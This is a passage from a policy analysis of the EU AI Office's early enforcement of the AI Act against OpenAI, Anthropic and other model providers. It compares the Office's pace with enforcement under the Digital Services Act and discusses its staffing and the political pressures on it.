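The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the available measures. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, was therefore wrong about the law when he told MLex that the office can't restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. His better reason for doubting that the office has strong enough tools is that a ban may achieve little if people can still get the model on the internet.

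The Commission answers the critics with its policy of starting with dialogue and using formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Before August, it also said it had built the structures and skills needed to use those powers. An official told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Given this policy, the formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are a sign that dialogue had fallen short, which fits the report that the companies' voluntary documents were insufficient.

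Dialogue is a sensible use of a small team if companies cooperate, because it can improve their practices without a court case. But outsiders can't check the results. The Commission has not published what any provider changed after a year of talks, and the incidents happened during those talks.

### The pace compared with the DSA

The AI Office sent its first formal questions faster than the DSA team did, but it has taken longer to open its first proceedings. The DSA began to apply to the first very large platforms on 25 August 2023. The Commission sent its first request for information, to X, on 12 October and opened proceedings against X on 18 December.

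| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First request for information | After 48 days | After 22 days |
| Companies that received it | 1 | More than 30 |
| First formal proceedings | After 115 days | None after 126 days |
| First fine | After more than two years | None |

A difference of a few weeks is too small to prove much, and the two teams' circumstances differed in important ways. The AI Office had a year of informal contact with providers before it could send formal requests, so it should have been quick with its first questions. But the posts that prompted the DSA team's questions to X after the Hamas attack on Israel were public, while the evidence about a failed test is inside the company that ran it. X also had no exemption for unreleased products to rely on.

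The DSA team published the deadlines for its first request, which gave X six days to answer the most urgent questions and 19 days for the rest. The AI Office has published no such deadlines, which makes it harder to judge whether the Office or the companies have determined how quickly enforcement has moved since August.

The Commission took almost two years to fine X after opening proceedings against it. At the same speed, a case opened against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 would lead to a fine at the end of 2028. Developers would have released several generations of models by then. Corrective measures, interim measures and binding commitments could take effect sooner, so they matter more for safety than the date of the first fine.

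### Staff, law or politics?

The office has shown that it can ask many companies for information at once. Sending more than 30 letters takes little time if most of the questions are the same, and the staff probably drafted them before August. Reading the replies takes longer. My guess is that two people would spend a week on each reply, so a first review of 30 replies would take 300 person-days, or about five people working for three months. The two AI Act units have 72 people and could manage even twice that much work.

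Incomplete or false answers create more work for the office. The number of companies, more than 30, also exceeds the largest number of providers in the rough staffing calculation above. If the office had seven FTEs per company, as the DSA team did in 2025, it would need at least 210 people. It can therefore examine only a few companies closely, as Touzet recommended. It seems to be doing so, since only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have received a further round of questions.

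The lack of a compulsory evaluation is weak evidence that the office is short of resources, because four months is a short time in which to expect one. The office is still reading the answers to its requests, and it can test a model for compliance only if it finds them insufficient. Only an evaluation of systemic risks could go ahead without that finding. An evaluation would show better than any letter whether the office has enough engineers, suitable computers and available contractors.

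Politics may also have slowed the Commission down. In July, after the Commission announced its fine for Google, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. In the autumn, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU was seeking American support for a global agreement on AI and hoped that the Democrats' midterm victory would help. Both gave the Commission reason to be careful with two of America's most important AI companies. But there is no direct evidence that it held back for political reasons, and reports that it is preparing proceedings against both companies suggest that any such pressure has had limited effect.

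A staff shortage is more likely to show in the work the office does not do. Its known action on safety concerns cybersecurity and loss of control, the subjects of the summer's incidents. Virkkunen said in an interview quoted by Inside IT that current risks are mainly in cybersecurity, but warned that models might later help to develop biological weapons. The office has not announced any inquiry into biological risks or manipulation, areas in which it seems to depend on outsiders. It wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright but has not announced a follow-up. If proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic begin and the copyright files are still untouched by the spring of 2027, lack of staff will be the most likely explanation, because most of the remaining work is reading documents and sending second requests.
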